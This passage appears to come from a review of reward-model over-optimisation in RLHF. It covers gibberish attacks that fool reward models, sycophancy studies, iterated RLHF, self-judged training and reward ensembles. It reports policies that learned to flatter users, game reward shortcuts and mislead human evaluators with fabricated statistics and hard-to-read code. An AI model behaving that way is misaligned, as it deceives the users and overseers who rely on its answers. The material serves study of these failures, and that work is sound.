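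Later work confirms that weak models use length as a shortcut and shows that other shortcuts exist. Rafailov and colleagues found that length explained more of the implicit reward in their smallest DPO policy than in larger ones. Correcting for length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) removed length as a clue to which answer was better. Lawyers and a language model prepared sound answers to questions about law and compliance, and the language model rewrote each one at almost the same length with a single flaw, such as an invented authority or a missing caveat. The researchers added pairs from an existing benchmark of general instructions. Eight open reward models scored the sound answer higher in 68–84% of all test pairs, but some did far worse on particular flaws. One 3-billion-parameter model gave the higher score to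 answers stripped of their caveats 79% of the time. Larger models weren't always more accurate, as a 20-billion-parameter model scored 80% overall and a 3-billion-parameter model from another family scored 83%.

### Nonsense that scores highly

A long or confident answer might tempt even a careful reader, but Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, looked for text that no reader would accept. They trained a language model to attack a reward model. The attacker wrote a reply, a program replaced each token with another according to a fixed table, and the reward model scored the resulting jumble. GRPO then made high-scoring replies more probable. The attacker had access only to the scores, not to the reward model's weights.

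The attacks mainly targeted Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2. On 100 test prompts, GPT-5's answers scored 17.5 on average. Eight attacks per prompt, scrambled with a random table, averaged 43.8, and all 800 outscored the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. When asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the attacker produced repeated programming terms such as "BrowserAnimationModule" mixed with fragments of several languages. This text scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. The attacks also succeeded 93–98% of the time against a second reward model, built on Qwen.

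The reward model doesn't give high scores to nonsense in general. Random tokens averaged −3.4, and scrambled replies scored −18 before the attacker had any training. Only a search guided by the scores found the rare strings that it greatly overrates.

Ordinary tuning is unlikely to reach these strings. Zhang and colleagues used no KL penalty, and the scrambling step let the attacker easily reach text that a normal policy almost never writes. The best attack gained 26 points over GPT-5's answers. With a penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, that gain can offset at most 260 nats, or about 0.13 nats per token in a reply of 2,048 tokens. A jumble of code and unrelated languages would probably far exceed that. The result shows how wrong a top-ranked reward model can be on unfamiliar text, but not how often tuning would exploit such errors.

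Zhang and colleagues also say Gao and colleagues found that over-optimisation gets worse with larger reward models and more training data, but the original paper reports that both reduced it. The two papers' experimental results are compatible, because a larger reward model can be more accurate on the text a policy normally writes and still fail on strings found by an extensive search.

### Agreement with the user

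Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a poem or argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

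To test whether human feedback contributes to sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's preference data using 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive each reply was. A simple statistical model predicted labellers' choices from these features with 71.3% accuracy, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of a labeller's choice. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred, and no feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points.

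The researchers then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, and compared the model's scores for persuasive replies agreeing with the user and replies correcting the user. The model preferred the agreeing reply to a bare correction 95% of the time. Some of this may be a preference for detail, since the bare corrections gave no explanation. The model usually preferred a correction with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the agreeing reply 45% of the time. Crowd-workers who couldn't look anything up also preferred the explained corrections overall, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. These workers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so a wish to be agreed with can't explain their mistakes.

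Best-of-n sampling against this reward model, with up to 32 replies, reduced two forms of sycophancy, agreeing with wrong answers and repeating the user's errors. Reinforcement learning against it increased biased feedback and made repetition of the user's errors more common. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed too.

Newer measurements suggest that raters favour agreement less strongly and less uniformly than the 2023 results might imply. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement by having a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each reply agreed with it. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which raters preferred the reply that agreed more, minus the percentage in which they preferred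 the one that agreed less.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues studied, crowd-workers chose replies as though they had written the requests themselves. In Chatbot Arena, real users vote on replies to their own prompts. Community Alignment collected judgements in five countries to study diverse values. In two of these datasets, raters favoured agreement more on valid factual claims than on invalid moral ones, as good raters should. The large figure for Chatbot Arena may partly come from people voting on replies about their own quarrels.

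Even a weak preference can matter, because tuning exaggerates it. If raters choose the agreeable reply over the disagreeable one 55% of the time, the ideal solution with $\beta = 0.1$ raises the share of agreeable replies from 50% to 88%.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that sycophancy can arise even when raters judge correctly. If most claims in the data are valid, raters correctly prefer agreement, and the reward model may learn to reward agreement whether or not the claim is valid. That would be a network error, even though the resulting flattery looks the same as flattery learned from mistaken ratings.

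Replacing people with a language model as judge can create the same pressure. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, including empathy and social harmony, from a set of thousands because they seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. They trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each value. Emphasising the values led to about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing them. Values chosen at random had effects in both directions.

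### Wrong answers that convince people

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a policy more persuasive without making it correct more often. In the first task, a policy read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second task, a policy wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests.

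For the reading task, the researchers trained one policy against a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes and another against one built from people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

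| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in evaluators' approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The policies' true accuracy barely improved. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than chance. The last row covers only questions the policy got wrong both before and after training, so it shows that wrong outputs became more convincing.

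Carelessness doesn't explain the change, since evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the tuned policy's programs. When Wen and colleagues trained policies on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and evaluators were misled much less often.

The policies tuned on reading tasks invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. In one case, a policy supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with fabricated economic statistics, and the evaluator accepted the answer because of them. The policies tuned on programming tasks wrote programs that were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untuned policy's program passed 58.3% of the full set.

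The evidence that reward models copied the raters' weaknesses is less direct. The programming reward was a pair of tests designed to imitate raters, so no network learned from the raters. The judgements behind the task-specific reading reward were made without a time limit, yet that reward led to the largest rise in errors. The reward model may have learned weaknesses that people have even without a deadline, or it may have rewarded persuasive writing because it couldn't check the facts. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that a policy can learn to mislead people without anyone intending it.

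### What fresh labels can correct

When developers discover an exploit, they can show examples of it to the same raters and retrain the reward model on the raters' choices. This can correct errors made by the network. Any rater shown Zhang and colleagues' nonsense beside a real story would choose the story, and training on that choice would lower the nonsense's score. The correction may be incomplete, since a network can keep a shortcut that the data no longer support, as happened with length on RLCD.

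Collecting more comparisons can reinforce rater errors. Suppose raters prefer a persuasive wrong answer to an honest correction 60% of the time. With 100 such comparisons, the reward model should learn a log-odds gap of about 0.4 in favour of the wrong answer, with a standard error of 0.2. With 10,000, the standard error falls to 0.02 but the gap is still 0.4, so the extra labels make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. If the tuned policy also writes more answers of this kind, they make up a larger share of the next set of comparisons.

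Checking the result with the same raters doesn't help, because their approval rises along with the reward. Developers' own spot checks may fail too, since, as Wen and colleagues point out, developers can be taken in by the same arguments. Sharma and colleagues similarly conclude from their work with crowd-workers that more ratings from unaided non-experts may not be enough to eliminate sycophancy.

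### Raters who disagree or have help

Raters disagree, and they judge better with more time or help, so whether an error belongs to the network or the rater depends on who counts as a rater. The correct answers in Wen and colleagues' reading task came from panels of three to five people with no time limit, who could catch mistakes that fooled the three-minute evaluators. Such a mistake might count as a rater error if the evaluators are the raters, but as a network error if the panel members are. Many ordinary raters might also prefer legal advice without its caveats, while a lawyer would see that something important was missing.

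This objection is right that the line isn't fixed, but developers can fix it for a given project by specifying who judges, for how long, with what tools and under what instructions. They can then have several people judge a sample of suspected exploits under those conditions. If most choose the better reply, fresh labels of the same kind should help. If most choose the worse one, the developers need a different labelling procedure. If the raters split evenly, the developers have to decide what they want.

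The rating procedure makes a large difference. On invalid moral claims, replies that agreed with the user had a 23.4-point advantage in Chatbot Arena and a slight disadvantage in Community Alignment, though the two datasets also contain different prompts and replies. Giving raters more time or better tools can turn a rater error into a network error, which fresh labels can correct. But the help has to be good enough for the task. Wen and colleagues' programmers had ten minutes to run the code and write their own tests, and still misjudged 45.7% of the tuned policy's programs.

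## What changes when the cycle is repeated

Many developers tune a policy in several rounds because fresh labels can correct a reward model's mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF as an ongoing process rather than an algorithm that developers run once.

### Three meanings of "iterative"

Researchers use "iterative" for three procedures, which differ in where the judgements come from. Sometimes they mean only more training steps against a fixed reward model, which is how Gao and colleagues produced their curves. In iterated RLHF, people judge new replies in every round. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) defines a round as training the reward model on human comparisons, tuning the policy against it, and having people compare pairs of replies from the updated policy. In self-judged training, the language model grades its own replies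 and learns from those grades.

Repetition adds nothing if the scores stay the same. Suppose each round takes the previous round's policy as its reference policy and reaches the ideal solution for the same scores $r$ and the same $\beta$. Every round multiplies a reply's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ before rescaling, so after $k$ rounds

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{k\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

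A single round with a penalty of $\beta/k$ gives exactly the same policy as $k$ rounds with a penalty of $\beta$. Ten rounds at $\beta = 1$ therefore produce the same over-optimisation as one round at $\beta = 0.1$. Developers have to change the reward model's scores to get anything more from repetition.

Christiano and colleagues collected new comparisons throughout training in their 2017 experiments. For language models, Wolf and colleagues credit the iterated approach to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Bai, Jones and colleagues, at Anthropic, had found that their reward models were unreliable for high-scoring replies. They attributed this to a shortage of such replies in the data, so they regularly retrained on new human feedback. Meta also used several rounds of RLHF for Llama 2.

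### Why relabelling should help

Tuning moves the policy away from the replies on which the reward model is most accurate. If the next reward model is trained on people's comparisons of the tuned policy's replies, it should give lower scores to any exploit that people can recognise.

The length example from earlier shows how this can work. A reply of $L$ hundred words has quality $2L - L^2/4$, so 400 words is best, but the reward model can fit only a straight line. If the policy's replies are spread evenly around an average length $m$, the best-fitting line has a slope of $2 - m/2$. Suppose tuning lengthens replies by $c$ hundred words for each point of slope. After one round, the average length is

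$$m' = m + c\,(2 - m/2),$$

so each round multiplies the distance from the ideal length by $1 - c/2$.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle tuning ($c = 1$): words | 150 | 275 | 338 | 369 |
| Quality at that length | 2.44 | 3.61 | 3.90 | 3.98 |
| Strong tuning ($c = 4.4$): words | 150 | 700 | 40 | 832 |
| Quality at that length | 2.44 | 1.75 | 0.76 | −0.67 |

With gentle tuning, the policy approaches the best length even though every reward model in the sequence has the wrong shape. If it had been tuned against only the original line, it would have added 125 words per round indefinitely. With strong tuning, each new line points in the right direction, but the policy overshoots the best length by more each round. Fresh labels therefore help in this example only if the policy doesn't move too far between rounds of labelling.

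New comparisons also cover only the replies the policy produces. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* points out that developers usually rely on the policy's own randomness to vary those replies. If the policy never writes a concise answer, no one can compare one with other replies, and the next reward model is trained without direct evidence of whether people would like concise answers.

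### What the over-optimisation formula predicts

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning allows a rough estimate of the benefit. A single round that moves the policy a distance $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, changes the gold reward by $d(a - b\log d)$. Now split that distance into $k$ equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model, and suppose the formula applies anew each time with the same $a$ and $b$. Each round contributes

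$$\frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\right),$$

and adding up $k$ of these gives

$$R_k(d) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k).$$

Repetition therefore adds $b\,d\log k$ to the gold reward. The average gain per unit of distance falls during each round, so stopping early and restarting with a new reward model keeps that average higher.

The table below uses the same illustrative constants as before, $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, at the distances where the gain from a single round peaks and where it falls back to zero.

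| Rounds | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward at 7.4 nats in total | 1.36 | 2.30 | 3.24 | 4.19 |
| Gold reward at 54.6 nats in total | 0 | 2.56 | 5.12 | 7.68 |

Gao and colleagues give the same formula and conclude that the benefit grows with both the total distance and the logarithm of the number of rounds. They also conclude that repetition does not affect the losses reflected in $a$, which they attribute mainly to noise in the reward model. They explicitly assume that the constants stay the same and that distances add up across rounds, and leave both assumptions for later work to test.

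They also expect the formula to fail if the rounds are too short, and the table contains an example. If gold rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the bound that Aouad and colleagues use limits the gain to $\sqrt{2}\,d$, or 3.84 at 7.4 nats, but the formula predicts 4.19 for eight rounds. This happens because the formula's slope is infinite at zero distance, so the predicted gain grows without limit as rounds get shorter. With these constants, the formula must be wrong for rounds shorter than about 0.2 nats.

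#### Do the constants stay the same?

The constant $a$ probably falls as the policy improves, because there is less left to gain. Gao and colleagues' larger policy, which started with better replies, gained less from the same reward model. A tuned policy's replies also tend to be more alike, so there are fewer much better ones to select.

The constant $b$ should fall if developers add each round's comparisons to the earlier ones, since more data reduced over-optimisation in the original experiments. But it could rise if the remaining differences between good replies are harder for a reward model to learn.

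Keeping the constants the same also requires each new reward model to be as good as the first, which may take as many new comparisons as the first did. The formula doesn't account for these extra comparisons, so a fair test would compare $k$ rounds with a single round that uses $k$ times as many comparisons.

#### Do the distances add up?

Gao and colleagues base this assumption on KL growing roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so that $d$ grows steadily. But they observed this in runs against one fixed reward model, where the policy keeps moving towards the same target. After the reward model is retrained, the policy may move in a different direction.

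Suppose a policy moves one unit in each of four rounds. It ends up four units from the start (16 nats) if every move is in the same direction, but only two units away (4 nats) if the moves are all at right angles to one another. In the second case, the formula would understate the gold reward at a given final distance, provided that each round still brought its full gain. But if a later round partly reverses an earlier one, for example by removing an exploit, the policy may use up distance in both rounds with little overall gain.

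The derivation also requires each round to continue from the last round's policy. According to Wolf and colleagues, Bai and colleagues instead restarted from the SFT model each time. With restarts, the distances do not accumulate across rounds and the $b\,d\log k$ term disappears, so repetition can help only by producing a better reward model.

### Four rounds in a controlled experiment

Wolf and colleagues ran what they describe as the first systematic study of over-optimisation across rounds, using the policy, gold model and two sizes of reward model described earlier. In each round, the policy wrote two replies to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose between them. They then trained a new reward model from the same initial network and ran PPO for 6,000 steps. They ran each design for four rounds, usually with eight random seeds but with four for one design.

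The researchers measured proxy and gold reward every 300 steps on 2,000 instructions kept out of training. The KL penalty had a coefficient of only 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 nats reduced the policy's reward by just 0.02 points. This weak penalty let them see what happened well past the peak in gold reward.

They varied three choices that any developer who repeats the cycle has to make.

| Choice | Options | Main result |
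|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons to train on | The latest round's; a sample from all rounds, with the total held constant; all rounds' together | All improved on round one; using everything worked best |
| Which reward models to use | The latest; the average of all scores; the lowest of all scores; a network with averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models |
| Where the policy starts | The SFT model; the last round's policy; a blend of the last round's starting and final policies | The SFT model was safest |

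#### Comparisons

To test three ways of choosing comparisons, the researchers restarted the policy from the SFT model every round and used only the latest reward model. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed below zero beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at these distances with all three methods. Pooling all the comparisons did best, especially between 50 and 200 nats, and the ranking was already the same in round two.

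With data pooled across rounds, the proxy and gold rewards moved closer together in each round. Most designs improved little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. The slowdown may be partly because pooling doubles the number of comparisons in round two but increases it by only half in round three and a third in round four.

The amount of data can't explain all of the improvement, however. When each reward model was trained on only the latest round's comparisons, it had 1,000 in the fourth round, just as in the first, yet the policy no longer collapsed. The fourth round's comparisons came from a policy that had already been tuned, so they included some of the replies that earlier optimisation had led to.

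*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) provides further evidence for this explanation. Its method collects no new labels. In each of several stages, it retrains the reward model on the old comparisons, weighted to reflect the current policy's replies, and then continues tuning the policy. The policy reached a higher final reward than with standard PPO, which stopped improving early. When a reward model can't fit every reply equally well, it helps to prioritise the replies the policy now writes. But reweighting can't supply judgements about a kind of exploit that appears in none of the old comparisons.

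It is hard to tell from Wolf and colleagues' experiment how much pooling would help elsewhere, for two reasons. First, the initial round used only 1,000 comparisons, and Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Pooling may look unusually good because it took the total past a similar threshold. Second, Wolf and colleagues didn't compare four pooled rounds with a single round of 4,000 comparisons from the SFT model, which would have separated the effect of more data from that of newer replies.

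The researchers also compared constant-sized samples that covered every instruction exactly once with ones that could include repeats. Full coverage helped slightly at moderate distances.

#### Reward models

Combining the reward models from different rounds might preserve what earlier ones had learned without retraining on all the data. With the 70-million-parameter models, averaging their scores was not significantly better than using the latest one alone. Averaging their weights made a difference only at moderate distances.

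Reward model size mattered more, with the 160-million-parameter models consistently leading to higher gold reward. They gained most from having their scores combined, either by averaging them or by taking the lowest. By the fourth round, both methods had almost caught up with pooling the data. But both require every reward model to score every reply during tuning, so the computation needed rises with each round.

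#### Starting policies

Starting each round from the previous round's policy saves computation, but it was the least reliable option. Policies trained this way over-optimised again in the second round and didn't recover, and their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Policies that restarted from the SFT model, with comparisons sampled the same way, improved each round.

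Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's replies had become less varied. When nearly all replies are alike, they get similar scores, so training has few differences to learn from. New comparisons between two similar bad replies also give little information about what a good one would look like. A KL penalty measured from the new starting point can make the problem worse, because it penalises the policy for moving away from its existing bad behaviour.

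Averaging the weights of the last round's starting and final policies worked better. This undoes part of that round's change to the weights. The resulting policies improved each round on average, and improved more with the larger reward model. Averaging the weights still did not fix the runs that had over-optimised most severely.

The drawback of restarting is that each round has to repeat the tuning done in earlier rounds. In the length example with $c = 1$, a policy that restarts at 150 words every round and uses only the latest comparisons settles at about 233 words, while one that carries its progress forward approaches 400. The choice depends on whether developers can stop each round before it does damage. If they can't tell when the gold reward has peaked, restarting is safer.

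These results don't directly test the formula for $k$ rounds, because the formula divides a fixed distance into shorter rounds and Wolf and colleagues ran every round for the full 6,000 steps. The results show what happens to policies that carry over-optimisation into the next round, but leave open whether many short, carefully stopped rounds would bring the predicted gain.

The gold model both supplied the labels and measured the results, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so a mistake that people would keep making could not show up.

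### Will repeated rounds settle down?

Ideally, the reward model and the policy eventually stop changing. Wolf and colleagues describe this end point using the theory of performative prediction, which studies predictors that influence the data they later learn from. A reward model is performatively stable if tuning a policy against it and then retraining it on that policy's replies leaves it unchanged.

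The theory guarantees steady convergence to a single stable reward model under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the reward model changes the policy's replies only slightly. Wolf and colleagues point out that PPO doesn't generally satisfy this condition, because a slight change in scores can make a very different policy optimal. In the length example, $c$ measures this sensitivity. The lengths settle if $c$ is below 4 and swing more and more widely if it is above 4.

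Even a stable reward model may be accurate only on replies from the policy trained against it, and could still underrate a much better kind of reply.

Wolf and colleagues compared the overall distributions of proxy and gold scores as well as their averages. The distributions initially became more alike but diverged again at high KL in every round, especially the first. Such divergence is a useful warning sign, but similar distributions wouldn't show that the two models score individual replies similarly, because the models could rank the same replies in opposite orders and still produce identical distributions.

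Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that ordinary training ignores an important way each policy update affects the policy's future scores. The policy's replies become training data for the next reward model, but PPO treats the reward model as fixed.

Their mathematics shows what an optimiser would maximise if it included the effect. In the simplest case, the reward model learns by reducing its squared error against the true reward $U$. The effective reward for a reply is then

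$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \big(U(x,y) - r(x,y)\big)\,g(x,y),$$

where $g$ measures how strongly raising this reply's score in training would raise the policy's average score. It is usually positive if similar replies get similar scores. When the reward model overrates a reply, $U - r$ is negative, so the effective reward is lower than the score. Writing the reply now would expose the mistake and reduce later scores. An optimiser that looks only at the current score has no reason to avoid it.

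Gauthier and colleagues call the resulting failure alignment collapse. The policy exploits a weakness in the reward model, and retraining on the exploited replies reinforces the error. This can happen even when the labels are correct. In their small neural networks, collapse was especially likely when the reward model was too limited to represent the true reward. Such a model can't be right everywhere, so fitting the new replies can create or strengthen mistakes on others. A reward model with more capacity should be less vulnerable, which fits Wolf and colleagues' results with the two sizes.

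The argument assumes that the labels reflect the true reward. If raters consistently approve of a persuasive wrong answer, $U$ in the formula becomes their approval, and an optimiser that looks ahead would optimise for it more effectively. A flaw that usually accompanies good answers can also be hard to remove by repeating the cycle. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, report that iterated RLHF failed to resolve this problem without reducing quality.

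### Updating the reward model at every step

If short rounds are better than long ones, the limiting case is to update the reward model after every step of policy training. Human labelling is too slow for this, and retraining a large reward model at every step takes a lot of compute. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, propose a version called R2M that takes less compute and needs no new labels.

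In one reported example, a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies. The policy learned to keep apologising because this earned more reward, and training eventually collapsed. A frozen reward model would continue to reward apologies however often the policy used them.

R2M gives the reward model information about the policy's internal state as well as the text of its reply. In the chatbot experiments, the policy writes eight replies to each of 64 prompts at each step. A small added module combines the policy's internal activations with the reward model's representation of each reply. After updating the policy, the method trains the reward model to prefer the highest-scoring reply to each prompt over the lowest-scoring one. A second training term spreads out the scores of the eight replies to each prompt. Only the added module and the final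 scoring layer change, so the updates take little compute.

The new comparisons therefore come from the reward model's own scores. If an apologetic reply wrongly gets the highest score, R2M labels it as better, and training on that label strengthens the error. The activations might help identify exploits. Huang and colleagues sorted replies by hand and found that activations were more similar within the exploiting group (0.67) and within the normal group (0.75) than between the two (0.45). This shows only that the groups differ, though, and R2M gives the reward model no outside evidence about which group is worse.

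R2M nevertheless did well in their tests. They tuned two chatbots against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model that Zhang and colleagues later fooled with gibberish. They tuned a third model, for summarising Reddit posts, against a smaller reward model. They also tried a simpler method that updated only the scoring layer, using the original scores as labels and no information from the policy. These are the win rates with GRPO, as judged by other language models, with the chatbot figures corrected for length.

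| | 3B chatbot | 8B chatbot | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 15.5% | 22.9% | 42.3% |
| Frozen reward model | 22.7% | 29.5% | 75.2% |
| Scoring layer updated on its own scores | 23.5% | 32.0% | 67.0% |
| R2M | 25.8% | 35.6% | 81.0% |

The chatbots trained with R2M wrote shorter replies than those trained with the frozen reward model, by 5% for the smaller chatbot and 9% for the larger, so padding alone does not explain their wins. In a test with a different training algorithm and the 8-billion-parameter chatbot, replacing the policy's activations with random noise cut R2M's win rate from 34.5% to 25.4%, below the 28.4% of the frozen reward model.

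The reward model became more accurate. On 1,024 held-out comparisons from UltraFeedback, it chose the preferred reply 77.4% of the time after training with the smaller chatbot and 78.6% with the larger, compared with 72.3% for the original. Since the process added no new judgements, part of the gain may come from training it on only the best and worst of eight replies. A reward model is more likely to rank such a pair correctly than two replies of similar quality, and what it learns from the easy pairs may carry over to harder ones.

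These results show better chatbots after a fixed amount of training, but they don't establish that continuous updating prevents over-optimisation. Huang and colleagues didn't plot a gold reward throughout a long run or report whether R2M stopped the apology exploit. R2M also moved the policy further from the reference policy than the frozen reward model did. Updating the reward model at every step can help it follow changes in the policy's replies, but detecting errors it has had all along still requires an independent source of judgement.

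### When the model judges its own answers

Self-judged training removes the separate reward model as well as the human labeller. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a well-known version, in which one language model writes several replies to a prompt and then grades them according to written instructions. Direct preference optimisation trains the model on pairs of its higher- and lower-graded replies, and the updated model writes and grades the replies in the next round.

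Training a model on its own grades can work if the model judges replies better than it writes them. For example, a model might make an arithmetic mistake in one reply out of five but usually notice the mistake when it checks. Training on its grades would then make correct replies more common. If the training also improved its grading, the next round could correct mistakes the model had missed before.

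A model that grades its own replies will not catch a mistake that it makes both when writing and when grading. If it treats a false historical claim as true, it may give higher grades to replies that repeat the claim. Training then makes the claim more common, and another round adds no outside evidence against it.

Huang and colleagues' simpler method offers some evidence about models that learn from their own scores, although a separate reward model gave the scores. The method helped both chatbots slightly but lowered the win rate for summaries by about eight percentage points. The results were almost the same with the other training algorithm, where the win rate for summaries was 66.9%, compared with 75.3% for the frozen reward model. Huang and colleagues write that the method beat ordinary training, but this is true only of the chatbots.

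*Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024) used repeated training on synthetic preference data to improve the judge rather than the policy. Wolf and colleagues note that this training raised scores on RewardBench, but the paper didn't study over-optimisation. Reward models that score well on benchmarks can still produce poor policies when used for training, so higher RewardBench scores don't guarantee that repeated self-judging will stay reliable.

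Small biases can also build up over many rounds. Suppose a judge scores agreeable replies 0.2 points higher than disagreeable ones, which corresponds to preferring them 55% of the time. Suppose also that each round uses $\beta = 1$ and takes the previous round's policy as its reference. If the bias stays the same, the share of agreeable replies rises from 50% to 55% after one round, 69% after four and 88% after ten. Human raters with the same steady bias would produce the same rise, even if every round used fresh labels. If developers restart from the original reference policy each time, the share stays at 55% however many rounds they run.

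## Remedies and how well they work

Fresh human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers have tried other ways to limit the damage from a flawed reward model. Developers can combine several reward models, train one on its own failures, add penalties while the policy trains, or replace the reward model with a program or a written rubric.

Any of these remedies can raise the best quality a policy reaches during training or slow the decline afterwards. Several published methods mainly slow the decline, which doesn't help a developer who can already tell when quality has peaked and stop training there.

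### Combining reward models

If several reward models make different mistakes, a reply that one of them overrates should get ordinary scores from the rest. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of turning the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$ of $k$ reward models into one reward:

$$r_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i, \qquad r_{\text{worst}} = \min_i r_i, \qquad r_{\text{uncertainty}} = r_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i - r_{\text{mean}})^2.$$

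The third formula subtracts a multiple of the variance, so a reply loses reward when the models disagree about it. Here is how the three formulas treat some invented scores, with $\lambda = 0.5$:

| Reply | Scores from five models | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bad answer that one model overrates | 8, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.4 | 1 | −1.5 |
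| Bad answer that all five overrate | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Averaging reduces the effect of a single model's mistake but doesn't always remove it, so the second reply still scores higher than the sound answer. The two more cautious formulas reject the second reply. No formula can reject the third, because its scores don't distinguish it from a very good answer.

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and ensembles of five proxies, most with 44 million parameters. All five were trained on the same comparisons and differed only in random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting values of the final layer. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

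With best-of-n, up to n = 12,500, ensembles ended with a gold reward up to about 30% higher than the average single reward model when the labels were clean, and up to 70–75% higher when they were noisy. The two cautious formulas showed no over-optimisation, but averaging over-optimised when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the cautious formulas reduced over-optimisation on their own but prevented it only with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01), which did not noticeably reduce performance. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which made the final policy considerably worse.

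Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*. They used human preferences as well as gold-style evaluation by a larger reward model. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and trained five reward models from each. They could then compare ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs with ensembles whose members shared one, like those of Coste and colleagues.

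They also had to account for the arbitrary constant in Bradley-Terry scores. Each model can have a different zero point for each prompt, which makes it meaningless to take the lowest or middle score across models, so they added a training term that pulls the two scores in every pair towards a sum of zero.

On held-out comparisons, the 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 replies, they chose different ones more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining run were more likely to overrate the same replies. With best-of-n on Reddit summaries and the largest size of reward model, policies beat the untuned policy's summaries at these rates, according to a still larger reward model:

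| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five models from one pretraining run, mean score | 87.3% |
| Five models from different pretraining runs, mean score | 90.0% |

In reinforcement learning, the larger model's score fell most often for policies trained on a single reward model, and least often for those trained on an ensemble whose members came from different pretraining runs. But even these ensembles failed when all their members shared a bias. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies were lists, but after tuning against the ensemble, roughly 50% of the policy's replies were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. When the reward measured factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

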